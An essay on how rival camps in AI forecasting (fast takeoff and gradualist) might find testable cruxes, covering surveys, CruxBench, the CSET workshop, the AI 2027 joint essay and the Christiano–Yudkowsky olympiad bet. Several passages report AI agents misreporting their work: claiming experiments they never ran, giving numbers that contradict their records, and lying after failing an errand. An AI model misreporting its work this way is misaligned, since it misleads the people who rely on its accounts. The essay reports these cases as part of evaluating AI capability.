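### Agreement about research but not about society

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
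| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

Both groups thought the acceleration was possible but unlikely. If it happened, they expected it to come from improvements after initial training, not from a sudden growth in physical computing power. When they assumed that AI could outperform people at month-long research projects, the gap between their medians shrank from 12 points to 2.5 points.

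METR concluded that observing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This is true if AI reaches it, but METR's summary gives no figures for what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching this level and the superforecasters gave it 30%. To be coherent, the experts would have to lower their forecast of acceleration to 19.5% after a "no", and the superforecasters to about 4%, which would widen the gap to almost 16 points. (This calculation treats each group's median forecasts as one person's, which is not quite valid.) After a "yes", nearly all the movement would come from the superforecasters.

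A shorter test was much less useful. Neither group expected to learn much from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, since many participants expected such scores by 2027 anyway. One participant compared it to teaching to the test, which can raise scores without building broader skills. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey about benchmark progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

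The participants also considered what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts among the participants thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not in that case, but some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the four extreme societal events, which METR chose as rough signs of explosive growth or instability. These included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts gave each event a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each one less than 0.5%.

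Both groups became more worried when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them didn't close. Their forecasts rose by similar multiples, and because the experts started much higher, the gap in percentage points widened.

The written explanations suggest why. The experts generally assumed that AI progress this fast would mean AGI, and that AGI would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, citing technical and physical obstacles and saying people would intervene. This doubt is close to the gradualists' argument that faster invention doesn't remove the bottlenecks in the outside world.

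The two groups disagreed about whether the acceleration would bring AGI and about whether AGI would then double energy use, and a single conditional forecast couldn't separate these disagreements. In a hypothetical example, an expert gives the first step a 95% chance and the second a 40% chance, for a combined probability of 38%. A superforecaster gives 50% and 1%, for a combined 0.5%. If she became certain that the acceleration meant AGI, her forecast would only rise to 1%, so most of the disagreement in this example is about the second step. METR could have collected real numbers by defining AGI and asking about each step separately.

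People can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey on AI research, the median expert expected the world's very large data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster said 86. But some participants thought the current building boom was a bubble, while others thought AI would let companies raise their revenue enormously without hiring. If the forecast proves correct, that won't rule out either view.

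### Getting AI to find cruxes

The Conditional Trees study needed 24 interviews and a team of writers, and its researchers suggested that language models might make the process cheaper. Two projects in autumn 2026 tested how well models can find the right question, which is the most important part of the process.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a 30-day period and gave a model up to ten news articles published before it began. The model then had to write a smaller yes-or-no question that would resolve within the 30 days and change people's minds about the main one. A separate AI decided whether and when the smaller question had resolved, and the researchers compared the main question's average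 market price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after.

The score is the KL divergence between the two prices, in bits. A question that nobody could resolve scored zero. The last column below shows how far a price that started at 50% would have to rise to produce each score.

| Source of the question | Average score | Equivalent rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to 57% |
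| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | to 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | to 56% |
| A random moment in the period | 0.007 | to 55% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

Only the top three of the eight models did significantly better than choosing a moment at random. The score for the best moment isn't a realistic target, because some of the largest price changes came from surprises or noise. The models were well behind the best ones available by the end of 2026. Since the scores correlated strongly with general ability (r = 0.90), newer models would probably do better.

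Claude's questions also helped other forecasters. When the researchers told three other models how those questions had resolved, the models' average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped less. Many of its questions that coincided with large price changes were about announcements and stated intentions, which moved the market but gave little information about the final outcome.

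Small differences in wording had large effects on questions' scores. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Claude's question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while a DeepSeek model's was whether they would arrest *and* charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the market moved, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits. Among pairs of very similar questions that both contained a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers. Someone drafting with AI should therefore ask for several versions of each question and check which thresholds and dates the two camps care about.

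*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can identify what their own forecasts depend on. When a model forecasts the same question many times, its reasoning varies. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which these attempts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. It compares three ways of finding cruxes, in order of increasing effort: asking a model in advance, reading one finished attempt, and comparing every pair of attempts.

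The forecasts covered 59 college basketball games, with nine attempts each, and 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 attempts each. The researchers took up to 25 cruxes that a model had predicted in advance and 25 that came from comparing attempts. With another model's help, they grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from.

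For basketball, 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The issues the models predicted were therefore noticeably different from those on which their forecasts later disagreed. Before one game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but one of the actual disagreements was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on 7 March, which anybody could have looked up. Reading one finished attempt came closer to finding all the cruxes, but still missed many.

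The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The forecasts came mostly from small, cheap models, and on the Metaculus questions the model predicting the cruxes didn't have access to the web pages that the forecasts would use. When the researchers repeated that part, the gap changed by about ten points. They also counted every crux equally, so the cruxes a model missed might all have been trivial.

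The two studies suggest having AI draft crux questions from real disagreements. A question writer could collect written forecasts from members of both camps, then have a model compare them in pairs and identify facts they disagree on. Some of those facts will already be known and won't need forecasting. Nobody has yet tested this on human opponents. The camps would still need to say how much each answer would change their views, because a model can't make that commitment for them.

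AI can help with the wording more reliably. In CruxBench, the separate AI could resolve between 86% and 95% of each model's questions, but its rulings matched human checks on both the answer and the date 92.6% of the time, so about one in 14 had a mistake. That error rate is acceptable when averaging over hundreds of questions, but the losing camp would have a good reason to reject a ruling that nobody had checked.

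### Stated and observed changes of mind

The Conditional Trees study and the METR pilot relied on people's predictions of how they would react to events. Both studies covered the long-term questions that the camps argue about, and showed where two groups expect to draw different conclusions. But people may not react as they predicted, as the concerned group found in 2023 when governments took an interest in AI.

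CruxBench had the big advantage of measuring changes that really happened, but it could do so only on questions that resolved within months. It also had just one price for each question. If an event makes fast-takeoff traders more confident and gradualist traders less so, the price may not move, and the event will look uninformative even though it widened the disagreement between the camps. Other news on the same day can also move the price. Reber and colleagues measured only which disagreements a model could predict, not changes of mind.

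The obvious next step is to combine the approaches by recording both camps' forecasts just before and just after a question resolves, then comparing the change with what each camp had said it would be. McCaslin and colleagues propose something like this for 2030, when the first large group of their questions resolves. Researchers could start sooner with a question about month-long research projects. If an evaluator reports that AI has overtaken people at such projects, METR's superforecasters should more than double their forecast of a threefold acceleration, while its experts should hardly change theirs.

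## Workshops and joint statements by leading opponents

The studies so far mostly used superforecasters and AI risk experts as stand-ins for the two camps. In July 2025, CSET brought together people from the camps themselves for a closed-door workshop, lasting a day and a half, on the automation of AI research. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, and included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

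Over the two days, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the two author groups together to write down what they agreed on, and Asterisk published the result in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In CSET's account of the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues explain why the camps find it so hard to settle their argument with evidence.

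### What each side conceded

Much of the joint essay depends on the concept of "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. Such AI could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

The *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that when AI takes over part of the research process, other parts will still slow the work, so research will speed up, but not dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology. They wrote that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

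Camps rarely name in advance an event that would refute their view. But nobody is designated to judge whether a system meets the definition, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is AGI depends partly on its environment, so they could still dispute a ruling based on laboratory tests. They also allowed that strong AGI might arrive more gradually, in which case their framework might remain helpful.

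The two concessions also make the argument take longer to settle. If both camps expect AI to look normal until strong AGI arrives, slow adoption before then doesn't count against the fast-takeoff camp. Rapid technical progress doesn't count against the gradualists either, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis.

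The authors may also have agreed less than their wording suggests. All expected that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Their median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. If, for example, Kokotajlo gave strong AGI before 2029 a 45% chance and Narayanan gave it 5%, both would say "probably not", but its arrival before then would favour Kokotajlo's view by 9 to 1. People who look only for opposite predictions will miss a disagreement like this, which written probabilities would reveal.

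### Four models of automated AI research

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Their report describes four. (CSET adapted its diagrams of the last two from a post by Kapoor.)

In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of the research. At first this might make progress 20% faster. Better AI then takes over harder tasks, and the speedup grows to 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. Bottlenecks don't last long because research is moving so fast.

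The fizzle model starts the same way, but improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability lets it do twice as much research per month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two will take 9 months and about 7 months. If each needs three times as much, they will take 18 and 27 months. But this arithmetic applies only once people no longer do any of the research. While they still do much of it, the two models are hard to tell apart.

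Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the rest takes. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 80 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes them 100 times as fast. The other work, such as choosing what to study, still takes people 20 days, so the whole project takes 20.8 days. That is less than five times as fast, and it couldn't be more than five times as fast even if the coding and experiments took no time at all.

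In the expanding pie model, researchers keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

| Model | Early signs | Late signs |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more of the work, and research speeds up slightly | The speed-up keeps growing, and people hardly take part |
| Fizzle | The same | AI does nearly all the research, but its abilities level off |
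| Amdahl's law | Coding speeds up much more than research as a whole | The overall speed-up stops growing, and the same few tasks still need people |
| Expanding pie | People move to other work as AI takes over their old tasks | People are still busy, often with tasks that nobody had before |

All four models begin with companies using AI more and research speeding up a little, so neither observation favours any of them. The work left to people is a better clue. Being stuck on the same few tasks for years would suggest Amdahl's law, while tasks that keep changing would suggest an expanding pie. Toner and colleagues expect information from inside AI companies to lag behind events. In a fast takeoff, AI might sideline researchers before the companies changed whom they hired. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such information secret.

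Benchmarks could give earlier warning. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder from engineering, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that good evidence about those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next.

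AI may not climb the rungs in order, however. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Some engineering, though on the bottom rung, is evidently harder for AI than some research.

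### Evidence that each camp can explain away

The report's central finding is that each camp has assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that performance would catch up once that software improved.

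The growing share of research tasks that AI can do has the opposite problem. The fast-takeoff camp holds that each automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. A gradualist can reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that automating those faster would only bring AI to the next bottleneck sooner.

In late 2026 the camps did the same with a much larger piece of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately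 slows progress much.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepted METR's findings but rejected this use of them. Faster AI research shows that AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything, because they expect that step to need data from outside the AI companies. Tadepalli argued that nothing in METR's report should change their minds.

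How well a forecast scores also depends heavily on the choice of measure. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantities in their scenario were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. By November, reality was behind the scenario on one set of measures and ahead of it on another.

### Untestable or slow to test?

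Both camps' explanations imply predictions that could be tested if someone put dates on them. If models struggle with a mouse and keyboard because of bad software, they should improve quickly once they have good software. The camps could choose a set of everyday computer tasks, agree on what software would be adequate, and forecast how many tasks a model will complete a year after that software comes out. Without the deadline, one side could blame the software indefinitely.

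The same approach works for the growing share of automated tasks. The camps could draw up two lists of research tasks, one of tasks that are easy to check and one of "messy" tasks, CSET's word for those that have vague goals, need a lot of context or involve other people. The gradualists' explanation implies that AI will get through the first list quickly and stall on the second, so it fails if AI gets through both at a similar rate.

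Some of the disagreement can't be settled yet. If AI hasn't hit a ceiling, one camp can say that there isn't one and the other that it is just above current capabilities. Toner and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could happen secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. A forecast question about the explosion itself might therefore resolve too late for anyone to prepare.

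Early evidence should be easier to get on whether an AI that can do AI research would quickly become good at other things. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task. They also point to fields where people must run one experiment before they can design the next. The fast-takeoff camp's expectations will look better if AI needs less and less data for each new job as companies automate their research, and the gradualists' expectations will look better if every new field still requires a huge and expensive collection of data.

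Narayanan proposed a broader test in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk. He claims that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. He conceded that this is too imprecise for a Metaculus question, but thought people could still test it by gathering many indicators and judging which worldview fits them better. This resembles Tetlock's clusters of small questions, and it has the same weakness unless the camps agree beforehand on how to weight the indicators.

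### How the joint predictions are doing

The joint essay contains several predictions with dates, some of them very cautious.

| Joint prediction | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is "possible" that AI will match or beat experts on the main existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | True of ARC-AGI-3 on one test setup |
| It wouldn't be very surprising if AI still failed at errands such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Open |
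| AI may still be too unreliable for settings that need high assurance | 2029 | Open |
| Strong AGI probably won't have arrived | Start of 2029 | Open, but Kokotajlo now expects the opposite |
| People will still do most jobs, and the world will look much as it did in 2025 | Early 2029 | Open |
| AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Already false if mathematics counts |

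The benchmark prediction covered every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It also covered the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, "or even v3" (ARC-AGI-3). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, but the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

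However, the model achieved this on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026). The authors had specified that a single system should be able to do all this without tuning for individual tasks, and that the benchmarks' own rules should apply. They didn't mention test setups, so a strict judge could rule that ARC-AGI-3 was still open. Most people would probably call 100% a success, and there is at least a year left.

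Neither camp gains much from the result, because both thought it was possible and they disagree about what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It places more weight on a few tests of AI research skills, such as RE-Bench.

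The prediction about errands can hardly fail, even if AI books flights perfectly in 2029, because its authors said only that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI couldn't. They were thinking about rare but spectacular failures, such as an agent that gets lost on a website, books nothing and then lies about it. One successful run can't rule those out. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, but a person had to step in once because the agent had forgotten where some login details were. A judge would need hundreds of attempts and an agreed failure rate, perhaps that of human travel agents, to settle the flight question.

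The authors' shared expectation about strong AGI lasted barely a year. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. This level of ability is close to the joint essay's definition of strong AGI. The two camps therefore now have the near-term disagreement that workshop participants couldn't find in 2025.

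In a November 2026 conversation, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). A "yes" would favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1, and a "no" would favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on, but their disagreement about an intelligence explosion would still make a fairly good forecast question.

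### Do the proofs of 2026 count as new science?

A series of mathematical proofs soon challenged the prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

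In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (November 2026). AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

A member of the fast-takeoff camp could reasonably say that this settles the matter more than two years early. A gradualist could object in two ways.

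The weaker objection concerns the word "independently". People chose the problems and built the systems, but human scientists also work on problems that other people give them. In some cases people may have contributed more. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues, however, wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas for their fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying it, according to Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). Only a very demanding definition of independence would exclude all these results.

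The stronger objection is that mathematics may not count as science. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof. The gradualists' argument is mostly about work that lacks these advantages, where AI looks much weaker. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions from scientists at US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

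The camps could therefore look at the same events and give opposite but defensible rulings. They could have avoided this by asking separate questions about mathematics and about discoveries that need experimental confirmation. A ruling on the question they did ask wouldn't show which camp was right, because both made the same prediction. To compare them, a judge would need to know how confident each camp had been.

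### Open-ended research as a possible crux

At the end of the joint essay, the authors said that they were working together on metrics to show which of their two futures was coming. They don't appear to have published any by early December 2026, but each camp has developed its own measures.

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts of automated coding on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether one exists. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

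Narayanan and Kapoor helped set up CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks such as publishing an iPhone app. In November 2026, they and a colleague announced a new research organisation, STABL, whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They think most tests of self-improvement cover only the easily verified kind.

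CRUX's main evidence for the chasm comes from an experiment on two AI papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

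The agents handled almost all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty rented machines. But the reviewers scored their papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something new. Both finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, although that agent ran out of money in just over two days.

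Epoch AI found something similar when it tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

This could be a crux because either outcome would count against one camp. If agents still can't do open-ended research at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher that year will have been wrong. If they can, the gradualists' belief in the chasm will be harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

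Each camp could still avoid conceding. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may not need agents that can manage open-ended projects, since much of their progress might come from improving well-defined measures. A reader commenting on the joint essay asked the *AI 2027* authors about such a case, in which AI automates 60–70% of research tasks and people still supply the creative ideas. If those shares measure working time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2.5 to 3.3 times. The fast-takeoff camp would have to say whether that is enough for its scenario.

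The experiment would also need changes before both camps could accept its result. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the main researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Twelve coauthors forecast the chance of a "weak accept" or better beforehand, and their median was 30%. Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who also co-wrote CSET's workshop report, are coauthors of the paper, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* is.

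A better version might use ten unpublished papers, five chosen by each camp, and mix the agents' work with human submissions so that the reviewers couldn't be sure which was which. Both camps would forecast the result. If the fast-takeoff camp gave the agents an 80% chance of passing and the gradualists gave them 20%, a pass would favor the fast-takeoff camp by 4 to 1, and a failure would favor the gradualists by the same ratio. The gradualists would still learn from a pass only that AI can do AI research, not how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

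## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the mathematics olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers on AI risk, looked for a forecast question they disagreed on and followed it through to a ruling. In 2021, Christiano expected AI progress to speed up smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected an abrupt jump. They bet credibility, not money, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%.

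Christiano expected gradual progress, but for a different reason from Narayanan and Kapoor. They emphasise slow adoption, while he thought sudden jumps are rare in fields where many people already work. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much the world would change before the most powerful AI arrived, so their bet is only a partial model for the wider dispute.

The olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who get four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, and the score needed for gold changes from year to year.

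### The search for a disagreement

In a written conversation in November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky first argued about something that had already happened. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games with far less practice than earlier programs needed. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. Christiano replied that his view was mainly about fields with many people working in them and a lot of money at stake, and few people had worked on this problem. He also roughly estimated that the field had been improving two- to fourfold a year, so another fourfold improvement didn't shock him.

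Yudkowsky complained that Christiano rarely said which concrete events his view allowed. Christiano offered to make predictions in advance. He added that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by pointing to isolated events that had a 10% chance on Christiano's view, unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher chance beforehand.

The olympiad was the best example Yudkowsky and Christiano found. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025, while Christiano first said under 4%. Christiano then went through the problems from 2011 to 2020 and judged how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. He thought gold would be unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in four, and possible in two. He hadn't realised how often four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. He raised his forecast to 8% and separately gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest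 problem.

Both men thought a "no" more likely, but Christiano made the bolder prediction because he was 92% sure of it. He disliked being in this position, since he suspected that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky, and he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion. The two had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world.

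Yudkowsky said it would be very difficult to find anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought only 25% likely. One reason is that Yudkowsky thinks the future is hard to predict, so he gives many surprising events a moderate chance.

Yudkowsky did consider enormous economic changes unlikely before the arrival of the most powerful AI. He named three that seemed more probable on Christiano's view than on his own: average programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years. But Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after humanity had dealt with the danger from AI. They did disagree about growth, but that disagreement might take decades to resolve.

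The olympiad bet didn't test Christiano and Yudkowsky's main disagreement. Christiano's main claim was that progress is continuous in crowded, well-funded fields, but theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate. He described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

### Epistemic bits

Christiano measured the stakes in "epistemic bits". One bit doubles a person's credibility relative to the other's. To get the number of bits, take the likelihood ratio for the outcome and find its logarithm to base 2:

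- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = log₂(2) = 1 bit.
- If no AI wins gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

Suppose an observer trusted both men equally at the start. She would give Yudkowsky 67% of her trust after a gold medal, and Christiano 52% without one. If each man started with 1,000 points of credibility, Christiano would in effect be staking 333 points and Yudkowsky 45.

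Christiano would need about eight independent wins of this kind to make up for one loss. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint about sceptics who keep saying that something won't happen within a few years. They will be right every year until it nearly happens, so they shouldn't get much credit each time.

Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits on average by his own probability estimate, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 by his. Both said they would have liked more bets.

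Yudkowsky's forecast of "over 16%" was also hard to score. If he believed the probability was 32%, a gold medal should have earned him two bits. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

### Was one bit too much?

Christiano's post originally said that someone who gave the two men's views equal weight before the bet should give Yudkowsky's twice the weight of Christiano's if Yudkowsky won. A reader objected that this update was far too large, because neither man had spent much time on the question. The reader would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 (0.07 bits) after a "yes" and Christiano's by about 1.005 (0.007 bits) after a "no".

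Christiano largely agreed. The arithmetic was right for two forecasters whose only relevant difference was these two numbers, but the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, and people wanted to know whose picture of AI was better. Christiano moved the claim about doubled weight to a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

The history of Christiano's forecast supports the objection. At his original 4%, a gold medal would have been two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano then read old exam papers, which told him nothing new about AI, and revised his forecast, which cut the evidence to one bit. Another believer in smooth takeoff who knew the olympiad better might have started at 15%, and then the result would have been almost no evidence about takeoff.

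Christiano also said how the result would change his probabilities, which is more useful than the bits. If AI won gold, he might raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would raise them somewhat less if AI won gold but couldn't solve the hardest problems. He didn't say what his probabilities would be if AI failed to win gold, but given his 8% chance of gold, they would have to fall to about 24% and 28% to be coherent.

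### Two wordings for one bet

The bet grew out of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI that required developers to publish their program before the olympiad began. Neither man cared about that condition, but each replaced it with a different wording. Christiano's forecast was about "an AI built before the IMO" that could win gold under the contest's time limits, while Yudkowsky's was about the "technical capability existing by end of 2025".

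| Possible outcome | Christiano's wording | Yudkowsky's wording |
|---|---|---|
| An AI finished before the July 2025 olympiad earns gold within the time limits | Counts | Counts |
| An AI finished in October 2025 earns gold on the 2025 problems without having seen them | Doesn't count | Probably counts |
| A new model earns gold in early 2025 on the 2024 problems | Doesn't count | Arguably counts |
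| An AI solves enough problems but needs several days | Doesn't count | Unclear |
| A company has such an AI but keeps it secret | Nobody could tell | Nobody could tell |
| An AI earns silver | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The third case caused an argument in early 2025 on the page for Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One trader wanted someone to test OpenAI's o3 models on the 2024 problems and settle the matter at once. Another trader, who bet against "yes," pointed out that the AI had to exist before the olympiad it entered. Christiano told the traders that only the 2025 contest now counted and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

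He later wrote that the two had obviously not meant to allow an AI to attempt any past olympiad at any time. But Yudkowsky's original comment had given success on past problems the AI hadn't trained on as an example of how someone might demonstrate the capability. Christiano left this part out when he quoted the comment in his 2022 post, so the two may never have agreed on the point.

Christiano said he would have given about 10%, not 8%, if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. With Yudkowsky's 16%, that gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, or about two thirds of a bit. The difference in wording was therefore worth up to a third of the stake.

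Before the 2025 olympiad, Christiano published detailed rules for how he would judge the result:

- The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and would get no partial credit.
- Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems.
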